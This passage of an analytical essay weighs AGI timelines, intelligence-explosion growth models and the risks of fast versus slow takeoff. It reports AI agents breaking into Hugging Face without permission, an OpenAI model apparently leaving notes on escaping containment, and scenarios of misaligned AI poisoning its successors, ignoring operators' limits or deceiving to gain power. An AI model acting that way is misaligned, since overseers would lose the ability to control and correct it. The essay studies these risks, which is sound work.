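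In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reply that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This argument supports making plans and building warning systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want. It does not show how much freedom people should give up to guard against a danger whose probability nobody knows.

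### Is AGI far away?

A simpler reason for calm is that AGI may be decades off. LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that learning from text does not teach a machine enough about the physical world. If he is right, language models should keep failing at some things people find easy, however large they get.

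AI systems have improved quickly on tests designed to expose such failures. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored under 1%. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% under its standard conditions. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a similar rise on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score there went from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although the organisers corrected the problems in between.

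These results are evidence against the prediction that language models would soon stall. They do not refute LeCun's argument, because mathematics and on-screen puzzles test little understanding of the physical world. They hardly affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which assumes that capabilities will keep rising and holds that tests are a poor guide to usefulness. For example, GPT-4 reportedly beat about 90% of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers do much more than answer exam questions.

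Forecasters disagree widely about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It set a demanding standard for AGI, which had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, was 2047. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is a reason to doubt that it is imminent but too high a chance to ignore.

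The institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Faster progress on tests may not necessarily bring AGI forward by the same amount, but it makes the 2050 date a weak reason for complacency.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap reflects the difference between a machine being able to do a job and being used to do it, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point. But a dangerous system could exist throughout those 69 years.

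### Research inside the laboratories

Slow adoption of AI in hospitals and factories does not slow research at the companies that build it, because they can use their own new models the day they are ready, without persuading a customer or redesigning a factory. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside checks, but they indicate much faster adoption than the Census data do.

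Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in an August 2026 essay, included in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The evidence is two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and they test judgement more than the routine work that takes up much of a researcher's time.

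Skeptics mainly reply that even successful self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. An AI that had redesigned itself would still need permission, money, equipment and experimental results before it could do much in the world. Leaving aside whether self-improvement would run into diminishing returns, this reply assumes that the AI would respect those limits or be unable to get around them. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in without permission.

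Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said he was not very worried about this, but he qualified his defence of their framework with "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Adoption figures would give little warning of a discontinuity, because the share of ordinary firms using AI could still be rising by half a percentage point a month when a breakthrough happened inside a laboratory.

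## Will the takeoff be fast?

A breakthrough inside a laboratory could begin a hard takeoff, in which an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three routes to one:

- hardware overhang: AGIs suddenly become very numerous, because plenty of computers are available to run them
- speed explosion: AGIs think faster and faster, because they design better computers for themselves
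- intelligence explosion: AGIs become more and more intelligent, because they create smarter successors

### Three routes to a hard takeoff

A hardware overhang builds up if computers become powerful enough for AGI before anyone works out the software. Once the software exists, its owners can copy it onto thousands or millions of machines. To estimate the overhang, Sotala and Yampolskiy compared supercomputers with the human brain. Bostrom had put the brain's capacity at about 10^17 operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had put it at 10^14. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10^16, enough for a hundred brains on Moravec's estimate but only a tenth of one on Bostrom's. The size of the overhang was largely guesswork, also because a computer's operations are not directly comparable to a brain's.

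Whether an overhang leads to a sudden takeoff depends on how much the software improves with each upgrade. If each upgrade made it 1% better, AGIs would take over jobs gradually, but a single upgrade from chimpanzee level to human level could replace much of the workforce almost at once. Language models have improved through many intermediate versions, which makes such a large jump less likely. But a company that has trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that soon after AI can do all the work of AI researchers, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

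In a speed explosion, an AGI that thinks at human speed designs a faster computer and moves onto it. It then designs the next one in less time, and the cycle repeats until it reaches physical limits. The weak point is manufacturing, because each new computer has to be built. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought machines might already run most of the factories by the time AGI arrived. If they don't, hardware will improve slowly however fast the designers think. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology as an example of a step that takes decades.

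An intelligence explosion depends on better software. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection produced human intelligence by a process that has hardly changed, and that people can do little to alter how their own brains work. A mind able to edit itself could improve the process that made it more intelligent. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that this works only if some powerful improvements make further improvements much easier to find.

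Most of the recent argument is about self-improvement, which no longer requires a mind that rewrites itself. AI systems only have to do the research that goes into the next system. Since better software can run on existing chips, an intelligence explosion of this kind would not have to wait for new factories.

### The last 1% of the work

As long as AI does only part of the research, the part people do limits how fast it can go. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days and AI learns to do half the work instantly. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project runs twice as fast. If people are needed for only 1% of the work, the project takes one day and runs 100 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 1 divided by the human share of the work, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

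Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that going from 50% human insight to 1% could make development "ninety-nine times faster", but they did not say faster than what. The number probably comes from a comparison with a project done entirely by people, since development would then be 100 times as fast, an increase of 99 times the original speed. Most readers would assume the comparison is with the half-automated project, but development would be only 50 times as fast as that.

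By this calculation, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while automating the next 49% multiplies it by another 50. Managers could therefore watch AI take over half of their research, see a useful but unremarkable gain, and wrongly conclude that nothing dramatic was coming.

It also assumes that the AI's share takes no time. If AI did its 99% only ten times as fast as people, a 100-day project would take 10.9 days, a speedup of about nine times. Even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for experiments to finish, such as a training run that takes a month on the available chips.

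### One laboratory or the whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could discover how to make an AI improve itself, and that the AI could then become superintelligent in weeks or less, before anyone else caught up. Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by many people, who copy and trade with one another. He expected AI to develop the same way, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

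Hanson's own economic model suggested that AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years. But he saw this as a transition like the Industrial Revolution and doubted that it was a major risk. The two men therefore disagreed more about whether growth would be concentrated in one place than about how fast it would be.

J. Storrs Hall took a position between them. He argued that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to improve itself in isolation, which supports Hanson's view. But he added that a community of AGIs trading with each other could improve rapidly and leave people behind. If he is right, a takeoff spread across the whole economy is not necessarily safe.

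Competition between companies has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But that is at the present rate of progress, and faster progress would turn the same lead into a larger gap in capability. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

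In a 2018 essay, Christiano used world economic output to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. He expected a slow takeoff because a slightly weaker AI should exist before a transformative one, and people would already be using the weaker one profitably.

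Anyone can check Christiano's measure, but it may miss what happens inside a laboratory. If hospitals and factories take years to adopt new AI, a company could develop superintelligence before the weaker systems had much effect on output. The measure would then correctly class the takeoff as fast, but only after it had happened. Christiano's slow takeoff could also count as hard under Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition, if the four-year doubling led within a few years to an AGI in control of the world.

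### When growth runs away

Economists and AI researchers often model the feedback loop with one equation. Let A be a measure of AI capability. It grows at the rate

kA^r

where k is a constant and r describes how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of growth. Capability then grows exponentially, and each doubling takes equally long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table gives the times when k and the starting capability are both 1.

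| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

When r is 2, the sum of the doubling times approaches 1 but never reaches it, however many doublings there are. A therefore passes every finite number before time 1, which mathematicians call a singularity. The same happens at some finite time for any r above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. They expect something to stop the growth first, but the equation could still describe a long stretch of growth before then.

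To find out whether r is above 1, researchers start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, technology improves at a rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as much. The exponent β (beta) is positive, because the easiest ideas go first and later ones are harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, A is raised to a power below 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

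AI changes this because better software also means more researchers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is C × A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting this into Jones's formula gives

C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β.

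For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes research about 1.52 times as productive (2^0.6). But it also makes ideas about 1.32 times as hard to find (2^0.4). Productivity rises more than difficulty, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If β were 0.8, the next doubling would take about 15% more time, and progress would slow even though machines did all the work.

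Eth and Davidson used past progress to judge which effect is stronger. When the number of researchers grows steadily, efficiency in Jones's model eventually grows λ/β times as fast as that number. So if software has improved faster than the research workforce has grown, λ should be larger than β. In one of their examples, the computing power needed to run a leading image recognition system fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, and that AI able to do all AI research could lead to dramatically more advanced systems within months, without any new chips.

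Their method has a serious weakness. Researchers in those years also had more and more computing power for experiments, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from the added computing power. In a software explosion, computing power stays fixed, so progress could be slower than the past suggests. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. This would help, but nobody knows whether it would be enough.

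Ord adds that A in this model measures efficiency, not intelligence, so increasing it provides more researchers of the same quality. He considers the model a lower limit on what AI could do, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the model can't represent the possibility that a million copies of a mediocre researcher would all get stuck on the same problem.

### The time each generation takes

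Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, objects to the equation itself because it treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps. Researchers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in that period, however large the steps are. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would shrink fast enough, because they add up to two years, but generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their total grows without limit.

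Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and digital researchers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes half a year, and as the doublings continue, the total time approaches a limit of four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than half a year, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip.

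| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a half-year minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 4 | unlimited | 16 times |
| 5 | – | 64 times |

With the minimum, the gain in speed at year 4 is 16-fold instead of infinite. The two columns are the same for the first three and a half years, so during that time nobody could tell from the speeds alone which path the world was on. Even with the minimum, speed then quadruples every year, which originally took four years.

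Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that a round of AI self-improvement can take. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but doing so repeatedly while the model stays the same would soon yield little. Improving the main training process takes months, and any particular step probably has some minimum duration. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over from people, then settle at a steady but much higher exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit.

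This is an important correction to claims about a literal singularity, but it is only a weak argument against a hard takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition of a hard takeoff requires only that an AGI take control within a few years, and a finite gain could be enough for that. Ord himself warns that AI research running at ten times its human pace would produce a decade of progress every year, even without further acceleration.

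His result also helps to judge Amodei's proposal for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days between generations. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. If each generation doubled capability, the total increase could still be 16-fold in a year. The wait would therefore prevent the most extreme acceleration but would not by itself make progress slow.

### Why growth might stall

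Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey includes several critics who think superintelligence will not happen at all. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that someone could improve indefinitely. Ord's list of possible limits partly supports him. Progress could end because of the chips, the type of algorithm, the training data, or a flaw in the AI that started the process. But a takeoff only needs enough improvement to leave people far behind, and McDermott's observation does not show that the limit lies below that level.

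The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal reasoners, capable in principle of understanding anything that can be understood. On his view, computers could at best speed up the experiments needed to test theories. Even if he is right about reasoning, a million machine researchers that never sleep would have a great advantage over a thousand human ones. His point about experiments is stronger, since a theory of disease, for instance, may take years to test on patients, however quickly somebody thought of it.

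Luuk separates these two questions by setting out what a fast catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI would require. The AI must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and then quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world. Luuk thinks the process is most likely to stall when the AI needs new knowledge about the physical world. This is a reason to doubt that a laboratory could go from a software breakthrough to new physical weapons in a week, but a weaker reason to doubt fast progress in AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

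Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, expects the distributed intelligence of many minds always to beat a single computer. He thinks superintelligence will come from a "global brain" that connects everyone on Earth. The history of science supports his view that groups achieve more than individuals, but groups can also consist of AI agents. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves before the attack on Hugging Face, although they also got in one another's way.

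In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues against rapid growth because good ideas become harder to find, any process has bottlenecks, and growth eventually runs into physical limits. The first problem is visible in chip research, where by the 2010s it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of chips as it had in the early 1970s.

In Jones's model, that figure does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether ideas become harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little more than four doublings. Density therefore grew almost five times as fast as the workforce, which would put λ well above β. However, spending on factories also rose enormously, so the researchers were not responsible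 for all of the gain.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because λ and β describe past averages, and a new obstacle might appear only after AI has automated everything else. His case is a good reason not to treat an explosion as the natural result of AI that can do research, but it doesn't show that growth would stop at a safe level.

### What AI has added to AI research so far

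*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tries to clarify what would count as evidence. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes an input to it, and AI has long had such loops. The paper reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for a much stronger effect, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee this. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote the paper say they want to forecast whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will grow even faster.

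By this standard, the best-known numbers from the companies are weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the first version of its coding agent, and the amount of code per employee has risen eightfold.

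But writing code is only part of research. Suppose it used to take half of a researcher's time and AI has eliminated 80% of that time. Then 60% of the original time is still needed, and research can be at most 1.7 times as fast. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, since an AI may write more code than a person would to do the same job.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. If that work no longer took people any time, and the rest took as long as before, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be smaller, because people still supervised Claude, or larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead. The rise from less than 1% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself. If it continued, the human share could soon be so small that each further reduction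 would speed up the work a great deal.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and the agents made only small contributions. A model that spent its whole budget would have had to gain about 4% to match the estimated human cost.

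The test measures how AI performs when others have already found the easy improvements. This makes it hard but realistic, since leading laboratories are in much the same position. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The contestants it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed and so do not appear in the record.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several prominent researchers have remarked that AI contributes to research on its own but picks only the low-hanging fruit. A robot with short arms might empty the lower branches in an hour, which would look like a huge speed-up, but people would then have to pick the rest at their old speed. To predict the whole harvest, one would need to know how quickly the robot's arms are growing as well as how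 many apples it picked on the first day.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The acceleration is real, although METR later revised some of the recent values downwards. But it began when AI still wrote very little of AI companies' code, so AI-driven research is very unlikely to have started it. More computing power and new training methods are more likely explanations.

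Ord also warns against using this measure to detect an intelligence explosion. An AI that never made a mistake on the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still be unable to learn continually or have original ideas. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI has taken over more of the work without yet becoming clearly better at the parts that matter most.

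On this evidence, AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that the speedup sustains itself. Companies also added staff and chips over the same period, and either could explain much of the progress.

### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about where this will lead. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then does parts of research on its own, and finally completes whole research cycles.

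Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to that point, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. In 16 interviews, people doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Computing power was the constraint mentioned most often, in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

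Both groups have reasons to be biased. Company researchers have seen rapid progress firsthand, and one recalled confident objections that turned out to be false. But their employers depend on investors who want to hear about rapid progress, and people who believe in it are more likely to take such jobs. Academics told the interviewers that scepticism is part of their culture, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being treated as cranks.

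The sample also makes the numbers hard to generalise. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed. They found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement or through a training programme for AI safety researchers, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many held each view.

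In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought researchers, forecasters and policy experts together for a workshop on the same question. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, trace much of the disagreement there to different pictures of how research works:

- explosion: AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next, until progress is 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast
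- fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early
- bottleneck: AI takes over coding and experiments but not, for example, the invention of new research programmes, so people continue to set the pace
- expanding pie: progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central even if it is rapid

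People can use these pictures to explain away unwelcome evidence. When the participants met, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected an intelligence explosion could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous. It may bring the automation of everything else closer, or only show that code is unusually easy to specify and check.

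Despite this, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should begin to prepare for one. They disagreed about its effects outside the laboratory. An AI that had automated AI research might still need a great deal of data, or years of trial and error, to become good at medicine or manufacturing. That delay could give governments time to respond.

### Measurements that could settle it

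The most direct test would be for a company to keep a small team's staff and chips constant for a year, let the team use each new AI system as soon as it was ready, and record how quickly the team's software improved. One suitable measure, which some companies already track, is the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If each halving of that amount took less time than the last, the acceleration would be sustaining itself. If each halving took longer while AI did nearly all the work, that would be evidence for a fizzle.

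Companies could also estimate λ and β separately. Running twice as many AI researchers on the same problem would show how much they duplicate each other's work (λ). Giving them a problem that others had already worked on for years, as METR did with the speedrun, would show how much harder later ideas are to find (β).

To apply the bottleneck calculation, outsiders would also need to know how much human work remains. Toner and colleagues suggest recording how often people review or correct an AI's work and how large the tasks they give it are. They order research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to choosing a research strategy. When they wrote their report, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Those two matter most for a takeoff, and clear progress on them might appear only shortly before full automation.

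Ord wants leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. A steady fall in these times as AI took over more of the work would be a warning, while a levelling off at, say, four months would be good evidence of a limit to further acceleration from that source.

Nearly all of this information belongs to the companies. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected laboratories to keep the AI that is best at research for their own use, so outsiders might not see the relevant models. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early indicator of a rapid rise in capability. They suggest that planners reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of this research. But they acknowledge that a company may not want to publish how much of its research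 is automated unless its rivals do the same.

Even complete figures might give little warning. Ord points out that small differences near the threshold lead to completely different outcomes, while measurements of intelligence are rough. If λ exceeded β by only 0.05, each doubling of capability would take about 3% less time than the last, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise. By the time the doubling time had fallen by 30%, capability would already have grown a thousandfold.

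## Does a fast takeoff make the risks harder to manage?

A late warning of an intelligence explosion matters only if people would have made good use of more time. That question is separate from how likely a fast takeoff is. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff very unlikely can still believe it would be deadly, and someone who expects one can welcome it because a slow takeoff would give many more people time to build dangerous systems of their own.

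### Less time to correct mistakes

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Yudkowsky considered a hard takeoff the worst case because it would leave people the least time to prepare and correct errors. They add that the available time affects which safety methods can work. In a soft takeoff, engineers could teach machines ethics bit by bit and solve problems as they came up, but a hard takeoff might require something close to a complete theory of human values from the start.

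Ord gives four reasons why rapid self-improvement might be extremely dangerous:

- AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond.
- A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it.
- Each new model would be a bigger jump, so people could not learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.
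- A developer a few months ahead would have a much larger lead in capability, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

Ord states these reasons briefly because his paper is mainly about the mathematics of growth, but a simple example illustrates the third. Suppose AI starts to ignore its operators' limits at a capability score of 5, and nobody can stop it once it reaches 8. If each new model adds 1 point, developers will see misbehavior at 5, 6 and 7, while they can still switch the models off. But if each adds 4 points, they may go straight from a harmless model at 4 to an unstoppable one at 8.

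The Hugging Face break-in was a warning of this kind, because the agents misbehaved while they were still too weak to do much more. But OpenAI had missed earlier signs in May, so even warnings spread out over time help only if somebody acts on them.

Even in a slow takeoff, an AI that helps build its successor could corrupt it if nobody checks the work properly, which is more likely if a new model appears every week. There is a little evidence that a model might try this. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) mention a report that an OpenAI model, during cybersecurity tests, left instructions for how future models could escape the company's containment. They caution that the location and contents of these notes are still unclear.

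### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking only ten years. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different course with "far more risks".

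MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that in a fast takeoff, technology would speed up while people and their institutions mostly would not. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would run faster but end the same way. They compare this mismatch to a century with the normal amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The comparison is a good argument that less time would lead to worse decisions, but more time does not guarantee good ones. European governments had about a month after the assassination in Sarajevo in 1914 and still went to war. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for fast progress. They do not claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate, since it could also bring cures and wealth decades earlier.

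Some of that preparation can wait until AI can help, but some has to happen earlier. A new weapon might arrive before an aligned superintelligence that could defend against it. Countries can also agree to share power much more easily while nobody knows who will have it, because a country that has already won has little reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start now on several measures, including spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and removing bureaucratic rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI when they need it.

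### Three risks of an intelligence explosion

The most prominent warning about speed is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published in September 2026. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

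They estimate that progress could reach ten times its present pace about a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research, if no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and if a law took two years to pass, 20 years' worth would happen in the meantime. They see three ways this acceleration could increase the risks.

The first is that capabilities outgrow society's ability to steer and adapt to them. Chan and colleagues expect this to depend on the field. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. In biology, they and Amodei see the same problem: AI can speed up the design of a vaccine much more than its delivery. Suppose it takes a year to design a virus, a year to design a vaccine against it, and a year to vaccinate everyone. If AI made all design work ten times as fast, attackers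 could design a new virus about every five weeks, but each vaccine would still take more than a year to reach everyone.

The second risk is a loss of oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the skill to fix them. Chan and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors (Ord's second reason) or escape from the computers their developers run them on. Other AIs could watch for such behaviour, but no one yet knows how to make them reliable overseers.

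Third, checks on power stop working. Courts, rival companies and foreign armies cannot restrain someone who can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A state with a modest military lead could turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does at everything else, which would give society more time. Slow experiments, supply chains and legal approval could hold back even a generally superhuman AI. Rivals might obtain the same capabilities soon enough to preserve a balance of power. The paper makes a good case for preparing, but it does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

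The paper recommends that governments monitor how far companies have automated their research, find ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. It suggests that companies report standard measurements to governments and outside auditors. Inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. To constrain an explosion, the paper suggests limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and networks with no outside connection for some tests. To prepare for its effects, it recommends emergency plans and better medical defences. The paper argues that this work has to be done before an explosion, since progress during one would outpace normal policymaking.

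Pachocki's signature illustrates how hard it is for companies to hold back on their own. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, he has also said that OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

### Why a slow takeoff might be no safer

Sotala and Yampolskiy also present the argument that a soft takeoff would be just as bad as a hard one. It would give many developers time to build competing AGIs. An AGI that respects human values has to turn down some profitable actions that a less scrupulous one can take. The less scrupulous AGIs would therefore gain money and influence and could eventually prevail.

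This takes time, so it is mainly a danger of slow takeoffs. Suppose two AGIs each manage the same amount of money. One refuses to deceive anyone and earns 10% a year, while the other cheats and earns 15%. The deceptive AGI controls about 52% of their combined money after two years and about 71% after 20.

The example depends on cheating being profitable. Over 20 years, customers might notice the cheating and leave, and courts might fine the owner or shut the AGI down. A slow takeoff gives more time to police and regulators as well as to cheats. The argument is therefore strongest where the harm is hard to detect or the state benefits from it.

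A soft takeoff could also leave more AGIs spread throughout the economy. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that this would make a later, faster takeoff harder to contain, since people could no longer stop it by isolating one laboratory. If the gradual start had also lulled people into feeling safe, they would be less prepared for the faster takeoff than people who had expected a hard takeoff from the start.

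A slower takeoff gives attackers more time as well as defenders. Righetti estimated the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic with advanced AI at about 1%. At that rate, two dangerous years would carry a total risk of about 2%, and ten years about 10%. If better defences halved the yearly risk every two years, the ten-year total would be about 4%.

That is still higher than the risk over two years, so a quick passage through a dangerous period could be safer than a slow one. But this holds only if the world is safer afterwards. If a fast takeoff ended with an AI that nobody could control, it would shorten the dangerous period but lead to a worse one.

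### Hardware that builds up during a delay

Sotala and Yampolskiy's hardware overhang is an argument against deliberately delaying AI. If developers stop improving their models but factories keep making chips, they will have far more computing power when they start again. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows very roughly 2.5-fold a year, so after a two-year pause, developers could run about six times as many copies of any new AI researcher they built. In the growth model from the previous section, with λ at 0.6, software would then improve about three times as fast as it would have from the same starting point without the pause.

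A single AI could also use the surplus. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AGI with some money could briefly rent a great deal of computing power, gaining a much bigger boost than one would expect from its budget.

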